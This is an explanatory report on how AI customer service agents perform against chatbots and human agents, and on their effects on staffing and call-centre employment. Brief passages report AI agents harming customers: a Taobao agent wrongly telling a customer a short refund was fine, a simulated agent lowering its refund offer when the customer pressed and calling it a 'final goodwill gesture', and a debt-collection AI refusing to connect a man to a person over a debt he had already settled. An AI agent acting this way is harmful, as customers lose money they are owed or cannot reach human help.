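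Satisfaction did not improve. The average score was 4.38 out of five for the AI agent and 4.45 for the chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups started with a machine, so a dislike of machines cannot explain the result. Customers may have been rating the news as well as the service, since someone correctly told that no bonus is due may be no happier than someone given a muddled answer. Customers scored only about 9% of the AI agent's conversations. During five weeks of monitoring after launch, weekly satisfaction averaged about 4.1 and reviewers found errors in 12% of the conversations they checked, though the mix of requests may have changed.

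The contacts that still reached human agents became harder. The share passed to a person fell by almost half, from 36.7% to 19.2%, but human working time, averaged over all conversations, fell by only 34%, which implies that each remaining contact took about a quarter longer.

### Nubank's AI agents and its human agents

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers, has published results for five AI agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares each one with an earlier automated system in live tests. It measures satisfaction by the transactional net promoter score, for which customers are asked right after a contact whether they would recommend the service. The score is the percentage who would (promoters) minus the percentage who would not (detractors), so it runs from −100 to +100. All figures in the table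 are percentage points.

| Type of request | Recommendation score compared with human agents | Change in recommendation score against the earlier system | Change in containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | −1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product explanations | −6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| Credit limit | −7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | −23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |

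Every AI agent scored better than the system it replaced and worse than Nubank's human agents, by margins from one point to almost 24. The comparison with human agents is not randomised and probably favours the AI agents. Gupta and colleagues point out that a firm can raise its AI agent's score by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to people.

In a later Nubank test, more customers finished without a person and were about as satisfied as before. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, replaced the model behind the card management agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 that anyone can download. They had first tested 29 model configurations on more than 16,000 simulated conversations so that customers would not experience the failures. In the live test, containment (the share of customers who finished without a person)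 rose by 8.8 points. The recommendation score changed by −1.2 points, a change within the range of chance.

### Phone calls and debt collection

Phone conversations can also fail because the software mishears the customer. Research that Wang and colleagues review found that voice AI could reduce complaints in some cases, but that when speech recognition failed, more callers wanted a human agent and customers had worse outcomes.

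The study that tracked customers longest after a call from an AI was in debt collection. Choi and colleagues looked at a Chinese online lender that phones borrowers who have missed a payment. Its AI callers had an obviously synthetic voice, sorted each answer into one of seven categories and replied from scripts. The lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first four days of calls, then switched them to human callers. A control group had only human callers.

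By the fifth day after the due date, AI callers had recovered 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers. Once people took over, the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed further over the next eleven months. Borrowers first contacted by an AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve payments. First contact by a less effective human caller, such as a beginner, had no such lasting effect.

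On the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with AI callers than with human callers. Borrowers also broke a larger share of the promises they made to an AI than of those they made to a person. Choi and colleagues think that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine.

The lender's AI was a scripted system, and the data end in 2023. A borrower has different aims from a customer who wants a refund, and customers might even benefit if they found it easier to say no to software. But the study provides randomised evidence that a poor first contact with a machine can have effects that human agents do not fully undo. The Taobao comparison of emotional escalations could only suggest this.

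Debt collectors now use AI callers on a large scale. The start-up Altur places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month with AI agents, according to Futurism. Futurism also retells a *Wired* story about a man whom an AI agent pursued over a debt he had already settled. The AI agent would not connect him to a person when he asked. A human agent eventually joined the call and confirmed that he owed nothing.

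### What company figures and surveys can show

Vendors and their investors report much better results than those measured in the experiments. Sarah Wang (2026), in *The internet ruined customer service. AI could save it*, writes that Chime, an American online banking company, cut its contact-centre operating costs by more than 60% and doubled its net promoter score after adopting AI agents from the vendor Decagon. She also reports "deflection" rates above 80% among Decagon's clients. Wang's employer, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has invested in Decagon.

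She uses "deflection" to mean containment, not resolution. A doubled recommendation score is hard to interpret without the starting point, since it could mean a rise from 10 to 20 or from 40 to 80. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the AI agent rather than from other improvements at Chime over the same period. The claim may well be true, but a large improvement over a bad chatbot can still leave customers less satisfied than they would be with a person. Nubank's card delivery agent scored 37 points higher than the old system but still 10 points below human agents.

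Company figures are at least recent. Wang and colleagues' paper is dated May 2026 and describes an AI agent from 2024, while a vendor can publish last month's numbers. Company figures are useful for showing what firms are attempting and at what scale, but firms are unlikely to publish figures that make them look bad.

Surveys of the general public measure attitudes, so they cannot show whether an AI agent handles a particular request better or worse than a person would. Sarah Wang repeats a finding that about a quarter of Americans would rather shave their head than deal with customer service, but that answer reflects years of phone menus, long waits and failed chatbots. Someone who tells a pollster that they prefer human agents may be thinking of a chatbot from 2019. A preference can matter commercially if people act on it by avoiding a firm, but a survey records only what they say they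 would do. National satisfaction indices are even less specific, because they score a firm as a whole, and its prices and products affect the score as much as its customer service does.

### Speed, availability, resolution, satisfaction and money

A shorter chat does not always save the customer time. Taobao's measure starts when the chat opens and stops when it closes, so it leaves out any wait beforehand and any second chat about the same problem. Chats also end early when customers give up.

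Availability may be the greatest benefit of AI agents to customers, because software can answer many people at once at any hour. Comparisons of conversations that have already begun miss this benefit, because they leave out people who would have hung up after twenty minutes on hold for a human agent. The debt collection study gives some idea of how much persistence matters. The lender left its smallest debts with AI callers permanently. After a month, they had recovered nine percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers had on slightly larger debts, but after a year the gap had narrowed to about five points. Choi and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the AI callers kept phoning almost twice a day, long after the human callers had started calling less often.

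Resolution is easier to judge by using both repeat contacts, which show whether customers thought the matter was closed, and expert reviews, which show whether the answer was right. Stoianov and colleagues used both measures and found that customers were no happier with an AI agent that made far fewer errors, so satisfaction needs to be measured separately.

The outcome that trials most often leave out is how much money customers get back. Many people contact a firm for redress, meaning a refund, replacement or other compensation for a valid complaint. In a Taobao chat that Wang and colleagues print as an example, a customer had paid 653 yuan for a product and received a refund of only 598. The AI agent checked the refund request, saw that it had gone through and replied that there was no problem. A human agent then took over, found a service fee that the customer had not known to claim,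 and refunded the rest. If the customer had accepted the AI agent's answer, the records would show a short chat with no escalation and no repeat contact, and the customer would have lost 55 yuan.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) includes a simulated complaint from a customer who had bought a $399 airport lounge membership for a trip and could not use it. The AI agent, built on a small Qwen model, offered $300. When the customer asked for the full amount, the agent lowered its offer to a $200 credit and called this a "final goodwill gesture". The customer then threatened to dispute the charge and complain to the regulator. The case shows that the amount an AI agent offers can depend on how the conversation goes, though one simulation cannot show that agents usually pay too little.

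The customer service trials described here focus on speed, containment, ratings, errors and repeat contacts, and do not report how much money customers got back. An AI agent that gave every customer slightly less than they were owed could do well on all of those measures if customers did not notice. Firms know how much they refund, so a trial could randomly assign valid complaints to AI and human agents, have experts decide what each customer was owed, and compare the share that customers in each group received. Choi and colleagues tracked money in this way for a whole year, though they looked at what a lender recovered from its customers.

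## How firms turn automated contacts into staffing decisions

An AI agent that settles a refund alone saves the firm the minutes a human agent would have spent on it. Managers can convert those minutes into jobs with a short formula:

human agents needed = contacts left to human agents × average handling time ÷ productive hours per human agent

Average handling time is the average time a human agent spends on one contact, including writing any notes afterwards. Productive hours are the hours one person spends on contacts in a year. A 40-hour week adds up to 2,080 paid hours a year, of which perhaps 1,250 remain after holidays, sickness, training, breaks and waiting for the next customer.

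### Why automating 40% of contacts does not remove 40% of the jobs

Consider a firm with a million contacts a year, each taking a human agent 10 minutes on average. That is 166,667 hours of work, so the firm needs about 133 human agents. It then introduces an AI agent that resolves 40% of the contacts. These will mostly be the easy ones, so suppose they would have taken people only 6 minutes each. The AI agent removes 40,000 hours of work, and the remaining 600,000 contacts average 12.7 minutes. The firm still needs about 101 people, 24% fewer than before.

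The table shows this result and two variations on it.

| Situation | Contacts handled by people | Average handling time | Human agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agent | 1,000,000 | 10 minutes | 133 |
| AI agent resolves the easiest 40% | 600,000 | 12.7 minutes | 101 |
| As above, but a quarter of the AI agent's customers come back and reach a person | 700,000 | 11.7 minutes | 109 |
| AI agent resolves 40%, and all contacts rise by 15% | 690,000 | 12.7 minutes | 117 |

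In T-Tech's trial of its referral-programme agent, human working time also fell by less than the number of contacts reaching a person did.

The third row of the table shows why a firm should base staffing on its resolution rate rather than its containment rate. A manager who sees that 40% of contacts end without a person and staffs for that will be about eight people short once customers with unsolved problems contact the firm again.

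The last row allows for customers who contact the firm more often when help is easier to get. The economist Torsten Slok makes a strong version of this argument. *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes his blog post: "Lower cost per interaction does not mean fewer interactions." Slok calls this an instance of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. His evidence is the growth of call-centre employment in the Philippines.

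In the example, contacts would have to rise by about 32% before the firm needed its original 133 people again, assuming the extra contacts are as hard as the old ones. If they are mostly small questions that people didn't bother to ask before, the AI agent will answer nearly all of them and the firm will need little more than 101 people. Extra contacts therefore save human jobs only if a good share of them are too hard for the software.

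The formula also uses yearly averages, but calls tend to cluster at busy times such as Monday morning, so a firm that wants short queues needs more people than the average implies. A small team needs proportionally more spare capacity than a large one, so some of the saving disappears as the human team shrinks.

### How a firm shrinks without layoffs

Contact centres lose so many staff that they can cut jobs just by not hiring. With yearly turnover of 20%, which is low for the industry, the firm in the example loses about 27 of its 133 human agents a year and normally replaces them. If it stops hiring when the AI agent arrives, it has about 107 people after a year and reaches 101 after about fifteen months. At 30% turnover, it reaches 101 in nine months.

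Nobody is made redundant, and the people who lose out are those who would have been hired for the 32 jobs the firm never advertised. The firm avoids redundancy pay and bad publicity, but it cannot choose who leaves. It may lose the experienced staff it needs for the harder contacts that remain, and those who stay get fewer easy requests between the difficult ones.

A firm that uses an outsourcer can cut back even less visibly by buying fewer hours of work. Any job losses then fall on the outsourcer's staff, who were never part of the firm's own headcount.

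### What service managers say they have done

Gartner, a research company that sells advice to managers, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 (Gartner, 2025). Of these, 20% said they had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. Another 55% had stable staffing while handling more customers, and 42% of organisations were hiring for new AI-related jobs.

*AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's newer survey, released in November 2026, in which 21% of 275 leaders had cut headcount because of AI. The increase from 20% in the earlier survey is well within sampling error, so there is no sign that AI-related cuts became more common, even though the models improved a great deal in between. The firms that cut headcount lost an average of 16.7% of their human agents over 18 months. If AI changed nothing at the other firms, the average loss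 across the whole sample was about 3.5% (0.21 × 16.7%).

Most firms in the survey preferred slower methods to layoffs. Hiring freezes were the most common method, at 45%, while 39% were moving human agents to other business units and 20% were using forced reductions. Respondents could evidently name more than one method, and Gibson does not say how many of the freezes were due to AI. IT-Online reports that Gartner also found 63% of leaders were gradually reducing frontline headcount by not replacing people who leave.

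That 63% is hard to reconcile with the 55% who reported stable staffing. Some respondents may have been describing a plan. Others may have let vacancies lapse without counting that as a cut, in which case the 21% is too low. The answers also depend on each manager's opinion about why headcount fell.

Managers expected more layoffs than the November survey recorded. In April 2026 Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of managers had made or were planning layoffs in response to AI by the end of March 2027, while 85% were giving human agents wider responsibilities. Old software may be one reason for the slow pace of layoffs. Ashish Nagar, who runs the contact-centre software company Level AI, told Carey (2026), in *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents*, that the main obstacle is often connecting an AI agent to the many ageing systems it needs to complete a transaction. He expects customer service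 jobs to fall by 10–30% over five to ten years.

In the November survey, 7% of firms had rehired people after earlier reductions and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. Gartner (2026) had predicted in February that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. If every firm in the 7% had made its cuts because of AI, a third of the firms that cut would already have rehired, but Gibson's wording covers any previous reduction. It also counts a firm as rehiring however many people it takes back, and the 7% is only about 19 firms.

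Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, blames a "cut fast, rehire later" trap, in which firms cut staff based on what they expect from AI, before they have seen results. In the worked example, a manager who hears that AI will handle 40% of contacts and cuts 40% of the staff keeps 80 people for work that needs 101. Queues grow, and the firm has to recruit and train beginners to replace the people it dismissed.

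### Cause or stated reason?

AI caused a job cut if the firm would have kept the staff without it. Outsiders can rarely establish that, but they can ask how much work the AI had taken over by the time of the cut, and whether the firm had other reasons to save money. MHL News' *Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI Will Rehire* reports Gartner's view that broader economic conditions, not just automation, influenced most recent cuts.

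Executives' statements about whether AI caused a staffing cut are weak evidence, because crediting AI can make the cut look like progress to investors, while denying its role can calm unions and customers.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, made the best-known claim about AI and customer service jobs. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats (Klarna, 2024). Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. It also reported that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%.

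The formula offers a rough check on the figure of 700 agents. If people had handled those chats one at a time, at 11 minutes each, Klarna would have needed about 4,000 agents working 1,250 productive hours a year. A figure of 700 implies just under two minutes of human work per chat. That could be right, because human agents hold several chats at once and many of the AI agent's chats were probably simple. But the estimate depends heavily on the minutes of work assumed per chat. At four minutes, the 2.3 million chats would equal more than 1,400 jobs.

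The 700 figure measures work, not the number of people dismissed. Some news reports have confused the two, including Chum (2026), *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 employees"). Klarna did lay off about 700 people in 2022, before it had the AI agent, but TechRadar points out that the two numbers are unrelated.

Klarna reduced its workforce mainly by stopping hiring. Fortune (2024) reported that AI seemed to have changed whom the company recruited, with engineers the main exception to the hiring stop. Computer Weekly reports that the workforce fell from about 5,500 to below 3,000 in the three years to the third quarter of 2025, as staff left through natural attrition and AI took over their work. Ordinary turnover could account for nearly all of the fall, because a company that lost 18% of its staff a year and replaced nobody would shrink by about that much in three years.

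This headcount covers the whole company, including marketing and engineering, so it is a poor measure of customer service jobs. It also excludes the staff of outsourcers, which provided much of Klarna's customer service. The company had reason to save money with or without AI, since it began 2023 facing steep losses and was reportedly considering a stock-market listing a year later.

In May 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person, and Klarna began testing a scheme that lets human agents work remotely with flexible hours.

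Klarna was expanding its use of the AI agent at the same time, though many commentators treated this change as proof that the agent had failed. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna seems to have concluded that it needed good human agents for the difficult contacts and should leave the easy ones to the software.

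Klarna's accounts are more useful than its statements about job equivalents because they show what it spends. According to its *Form 6-K* (2026), Klarna spent $51 million on "customer service and operations", a category broader than customer service alone, in the last quarter of 2025. This was 10% more than a year earlier, or 2% more after adjusting for exchange rates. The value of purchases made through Klarna grew by 32% over the same period, or 23% after the same adjustment. This spending therefore grew much more slowly than the business, as it should if AI was absorbing the extra contacts.

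The gap had narrowed by the second quarter of 2026. Klarna (2026) reported that customer service and operations costs rose 14% in a year, from $51 million to $58 million, while purchases grew 18% and active customers 8%. These costs per active customer therefore rose about 5%, although exchange rates may explain part of that. The increase could come from the return to human agents, new banking products that produce harder questions, or costs unrelated to service.

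Klarna prefers to cite revenue per employee, which reached nearly $1.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, four times the 2022 level (Klarna first-quarter results, 2026). That ratio rises when sales grow and excludes outsourced staff, so it cannot show how many human agents AI replaced. The accounts make it likely that AI let Klarna grow with fewer human agents than it otherwise would have needed, but they don't show how many fewer.

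### Salesforce

Salesforce, an American customer-management software company, made a much larger cut in its own customer support. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that he needed "less heads" and that the support staff had gone from about 9,000 to about 5,000, Customer Experience Dive reported. He credited AI agents that had handled millions of conversations.

A fall from 9,000 to 5,000 is 44%. If an easy contact takes 60% of the average handling time, as in the worked example, the AI would have to resolve about 74% of all contacts to save that much human work. Salesforce's proportions will differ because its customers are businesses with technical questions, but a cut of this size would still need a very high resolution rate or other changes as well.

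Salesforce's explanation is consistent with the turnover calculation. The company told reporters that it had fewer support cases and no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers. It also said it had moved hundreds of employees into sales and other departments, so not all of the 4,000 jobs ended in dismissals.

Salesforce also sells the AI agents that Benioff credited, so the estimate of 4,000 helps advertise its product. AI probably did cause a large part of the reduction, because the company described a specific mechanism, in which cases fell and it stopped filling vacancies. But nobody outside the company can separate the effect of AI from savings it might have made anyway.

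### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot was taking calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. At ten minutes a call, that saves about 17,300 hours a year, the work of 14 people. Saving the work of 45 people would require calls averaging more than half an hour.

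The Finance Sector Union, which took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank, which had given AI as the reason for the cuts, apologised. It admitted that it had not properly considered all the needs of the business and that the jobs were not redundant, and it offered the 45 people the chance to stay.

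A year later the bank made a larger cut with better grounds. It removed hundreds of contractors from a chat-support operation in Johannesburg as AI took on more conversations, according to a Bloomberg report retold by Carey. The contractors worked for an outsourcer, Nutun. The bank said in May 2026 that its chat platform was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a human agent. Unless the bank also checked that the problems were solved, that figure measures only containment. Still, the cut was in the channel the software had largely taken over, so AI is a plausible cause.

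The bank also added more than 140 jobs at its Australian contact centres over six months. The losses were among contractors in South Africa, because simple chats are the easiest work to automate and often the work that firms had already sent abroad.

### Uber and Centrica

In July 2026 Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its community operations team, which handles customer support. A spokesperson said the changes were meant to "simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration, and continue to embrace AI". Carey notes that Uber has not attributed every lost job to AI alone.

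An internal Uber memo suggests a different order of events from the one at Salesforce. Megha Yethadka, the head of the team, wrote, "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes." On this account, Uber was reorganising so that it could automate more later, not simply cutting staff whose contacts AI had already resolved. Expected automation can be a real cause of a cut, but Ross's trap is also most likely in this situation, because the firm loses the people before it knows how many contacts the AI can resolve.

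Centrica, which owns British Gas, announced about 1,300 job cuts on 23 July 2026. The cuts included a proposed reduction of about 500 staff in customer operations, along with some outsourced jobs abroad, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *British Gas owner Centrica to cut 1,300 jobs* (2026). Four days later, IBTimes UK's *British Gas Owner's AI Drive Leaves 1,300 Call Centre Workers Without Jobs* (2026) described all the cuts as customer service jobs and blamed them on AI.

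Centrica's chief executive, Chris O'Shea, told reporters that "AI isn't driving these particular job reductions; that's mainly due to changing customer behaviour." According to *Humans actually prefer talking to an AI than a support person* (Mangalam, 2026), he argued that people are moving towards digital channels and AI tools.

These explanations overlap. A customer who submits a meter reading in an app instead of phoning gives human agents one less contact to handle, whether the app uses a language model or an ordinary form. O'Shea could therefore be right that AI was not the main cause, even if automation more broadly was. Settling the question would require knowing which phone contacts disappeared and what replaced them.

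Centrica also had financial reasons to cut jobs. Its core profit for the first half of the year had fallen 18%, and its shares dropped as much as 10% on the day of the announcement. In November, *Британская газовая компания Centrica уволит сотни сотрудников, сообщает Sky News* (2026), a summary of a Sky News report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, said the company would cut hundreds more jobs to reduce costs.

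## What the employment data show

Announcements by individual firms cannot show whether customer service jobs are disappearing overall, because the work a firm drops may go to an outsourcer or another country. Counts of a whole occupation or industry can capture such moves. Two counts of call-centre jobs published in 2026 seem to contradict each other.

In October 2026, Revelio Labs, an American company that sells workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call center headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

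Fortune reported the opposite in May 2026 and again in August. Rogelberg wrote that overseas call-centre employment was still soaring, citing Slok's figures for the Philippines, the largest call-centre employer. Those figures show 2 million call-centre workers there in 2025, nearly double the number in 2016, with growth every year.

### What each source counts

Revelio counts people by occupation, using online professional profiles on which workers list their own jobs. This lets it apply one method to many countries and distinguish customer service agents from accountants at the same outsourcer. But many call-centre workers have no profile, and others forget to update theirs when they leave, so Revelio has to estimate the missing people. If fewer workers kept profiles each year, its count would fall even if employment had not.

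A second Revelio finding makes that explanation less likely. In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount moved in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Since then, call-centre headcount there has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general decline in the use of profiles would have lowered both counts.

Slok's figures come from IBPAP, the Philippine outsourcing trade association, and cover the whole industry, including back-office processing and IT services. IBPAP's *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* gives 1.15 million workers in 2016 and 1.89 million in 2025, a rise of 64%, well short of doubling.

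Still, most of these people work in contact centres. The Philippine contact-centre association counted 1.68 million workers in 2025, 89% of the industry total and 60,000 more than in 2024, according to Newsbytes.PH (2026). So Slok was right that Philippine call centres were growing, though he used the wrong total. The association's count probably includes trainers, supervisors and office staff at contact-centre companies, whom Revelio would classify separately.

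### How both can be true

The Philippines has roughly a tenth of the world's call-centre workers. Suppose its share was a tenth at the December 2023 peak and its workforce has since grown by a tenth, close to the Philippine industry's growth from 2023 to 2025. Headcount everywhere else would then have had to fall by about 7% for the world total to fall by 5.3%. That is plausible, since Revelio says the decline began in high-income countries, and American figures show a drop of nearly 5% in a single year.

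Lower wages give firms a reason to move call-centre work from the United States to the Philippines. Filipino call-centre workers earn between about $243 and $1,948 a month, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States, according to Rogelberg. A firm could give its easy contacts to an AI agent and send many of the rest to Manila, which would reduce American jobs and increase Philippine ones.

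The two accounts still partly conflict. Revelio reports that call centres in middle-income countries, which include the Philippines, have stalled or declined. The Philippines may be an exception within the group, or the two methods may produce different results for the same workers.

Growth in the Philippines has also slowed. The table uses IBPAP's totals for the whole industry, with growth rates calculated from them.

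| Year | Workers (millions) | Growth in workers | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.57 | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| 2023 | 1.70 | 8.3% | 9.2% |
| 2024 | 1.82 | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| 2025 | 1.89 | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 | 2.6% | 5.0% |

Forecasts for 2026 vary. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines weaponizes GenAI to snatch market share from India's BPOs* (2026) gives 1.97 million workers, which would mean growth of about 4%, half the 2023 rate. Revenue is now growing faster than the workforce. Software doing more of the work could explain this, but so could higher prices or a shift to better-paid services.

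The official count may also miss some losses. Philippine law lets an employer put staff on "floating status", without work, for up to six months before it has to dismiss them or take them back. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that labour unions cite thousands of such workers, including at least 1,500 allegedly at a single outsourcer. If employers still count these workers as staff, the industry total falls months after the work has gone.

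Slok also points to falling unemployment, from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026 in the Philippines, and from about 7% to 6% in India, the other big outsourcing country. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and a national rate is far too broad to show a change in one industry. The Philippine labour force numbers roughly 50 million, so if 5% of contact-centre workers lost their jobs and found no others, unemployment would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. The Philippine rate in Rogelberg's August article is about one percentage point higher than the rate in the May version, whose data ran to March.

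The Indian unemployment rate is even less informative, because call-centre workers are a smaller share of India's much larger workforce. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to take over tasks that outsourcing workers in both countries used to do, but that does not show how many jobs have been lost.

### The United States

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, updated in August 2026, puts the number of these workers in the United States at 2,666,000 in 2025. Many of them do not work in call centres. Retailers employ 15%, some of them at shop counters, and insurers employ 12%. Business support services, the category that includes most outsourcers, employ only 8%.

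The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* lists 2,858,710 customer service representatives. The Daily Herald reported that the number fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, which implies a total of about 2.6 million. The occupation therefore lost about 9% of its jobs in two years. These figures come from the Bureau's yearly survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed and so gives slightly lower totals than counts that include them. Because the Bureau pools three years of responses for each estimate, sudden changes show up gradually, and the true fall may have been steeper.

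Employment fell less sharply across the whole group of 18 occupations that the Bureau has flagged as exposed to AI, which together have about 10 million jobs. It fell by 0.2% over the same year, while total employment rose by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Customer service representatives had the largest losses in the group.

Employers could have made a cut of this size without layoffs. The Bureau expects about 289,500 openings a year over the next decade, all to replace people who retire or move to other occupations. If a similar number left in the year to May 2025, employers only had to leave a little under half of the vacancies unfilled. This fits Gartner's finding that hiring freezes were the most common way to cut jobs.

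### Young workers and "Canaries in the Coal Mine?"

If firms shrink by not hiring, people looking for a first job should be affected before anyone else. The best-known evidence that they are comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and updated a year later. Erik Brynjolfsson, who also co-wrote the study of GPT-3 in technical support, wrote it with two Stanford colleagues. The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026.

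The study sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, then tracked employment in each group by age. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of these workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). In the data to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

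Older workers showed no comparable gap. The overall effect is small because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by 4%, compared with 6% across the sample.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations. Those already employed were no more likely to leave or lose their jobs than before. Base pay barely changed, although the payroll figures leave out the bonuses and overtime that make up a good part of many human agents' income.

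Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that early-career employment fell substantially in customer support and software development, among other occupations. According to Newswav's *AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO*, Stanford's *2026 AI Index Report* shows the same split between younger and older customer support staff. The Stanford report probably relies on the same payroll data and so adds little independent support.

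The result is surprising because AI assistants helped beginners most in experiments, which should make beginners more attractive to hire. But an AI agent takes over the simple customer contacts on which beginners used to learn the job, and leaves the ones that need experience. The payroll data fit this difference between assistants and agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment of the youngest workers was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in automation, but had no clear relationship with use that helped a person do the task.

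### Interest rates, over-hiring, offshoring or AI?

Occupations that use AI differ from others in many ways, and critics have proposed several other reasons why young people in them are struggling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI, but they did check whether the employment gap remains when they compare occupations that are otherwise similar. The table shows, in percentage points, how far employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

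| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (weak evidence) | −5.9 (could be chance) |
| All three | −8.0 (could be chance) | −5.1 (could be chance) |

Higher interest rates could also have reduced hiring, since the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But they should reduce employment most in jobs that are sensitive to borrowing costs, such as construction, and these jobs tend to have low exposure to AI. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries,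 so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work.

Pandemic over-hiring would explain a fall back to normal, followed by stability. Employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its pre-pandemic relative level by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Customer service may also have over-hired, since online shopping and cancelled travel led to many customer contacts in 2020, but the payroll analysis does not test this separately.

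Offshoring is harder to rule out as an explanation for customer service than for the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern among young workers in in-person jobs, such as bank teller, which firms cannot easily move abroad. That is evidence against offshoring as the main cause across all occupations, but it is weak evidence about call centres, which firms have been moving abroad since the 1990s.

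The United States lost 130,000 customer service representatives in the twelve months to May 2025. The Philippine industry added about 120,000 workers in 2024 and 70,000 in 2025, so perhaps 100,000 over the same twelve months. Even if every new Filipino worker had replaced an American, about a quarter of the American loss would remain unexplained, and many of them serve customers in other countries or do other work. But India, Latin America and South Africa also take American calls, so offshoring could still account for much of the fall.

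A worldwide count is the better test, because offshoring moves jobs without removing them. If offshoring were the only cause of American losses, the world total would hold steady. Revelio's total has fallen for two years, which suggests that something else is also reducing the work. But Americans are probably more likely than Filipinos to have an online profile, so unless Revelio corrects for that fully, a job that moved from Ohio to Cebu could drop out of its count.

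Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result most, cutting the gap by half or more. This could mean that something else is hurting young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. It could also mean that the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, since language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. Most customer service jobs don't require a degree, so the result for occupations with few graduates is more relevant to them. Among those occupations, the most exposed lost young workers and the least exposed gained them, and this pattern extended to workers up to age 30.

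The payroll sample may also not represent the country. It over-represents large firms, and jobs may have moved to small new companies that ADP does not cover. In a big government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, against 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains part of the difference.

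### Anthropic's labour-market study

*Labor Market Impacts of AI*, a 2026 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, counts a task as exposed if a language model could do it and people use Claude to automate it at work. Nicastro's *Anthropic Finds Customer Service Reps Among Jobs Most Vulnerable to AI* reports that customer service representatives ranked second in exposure at 70.1%, behind computer programmers at 74.5%. The figure describes the tasks in the job, not the share of jobs or customer contacts that software has taken over.

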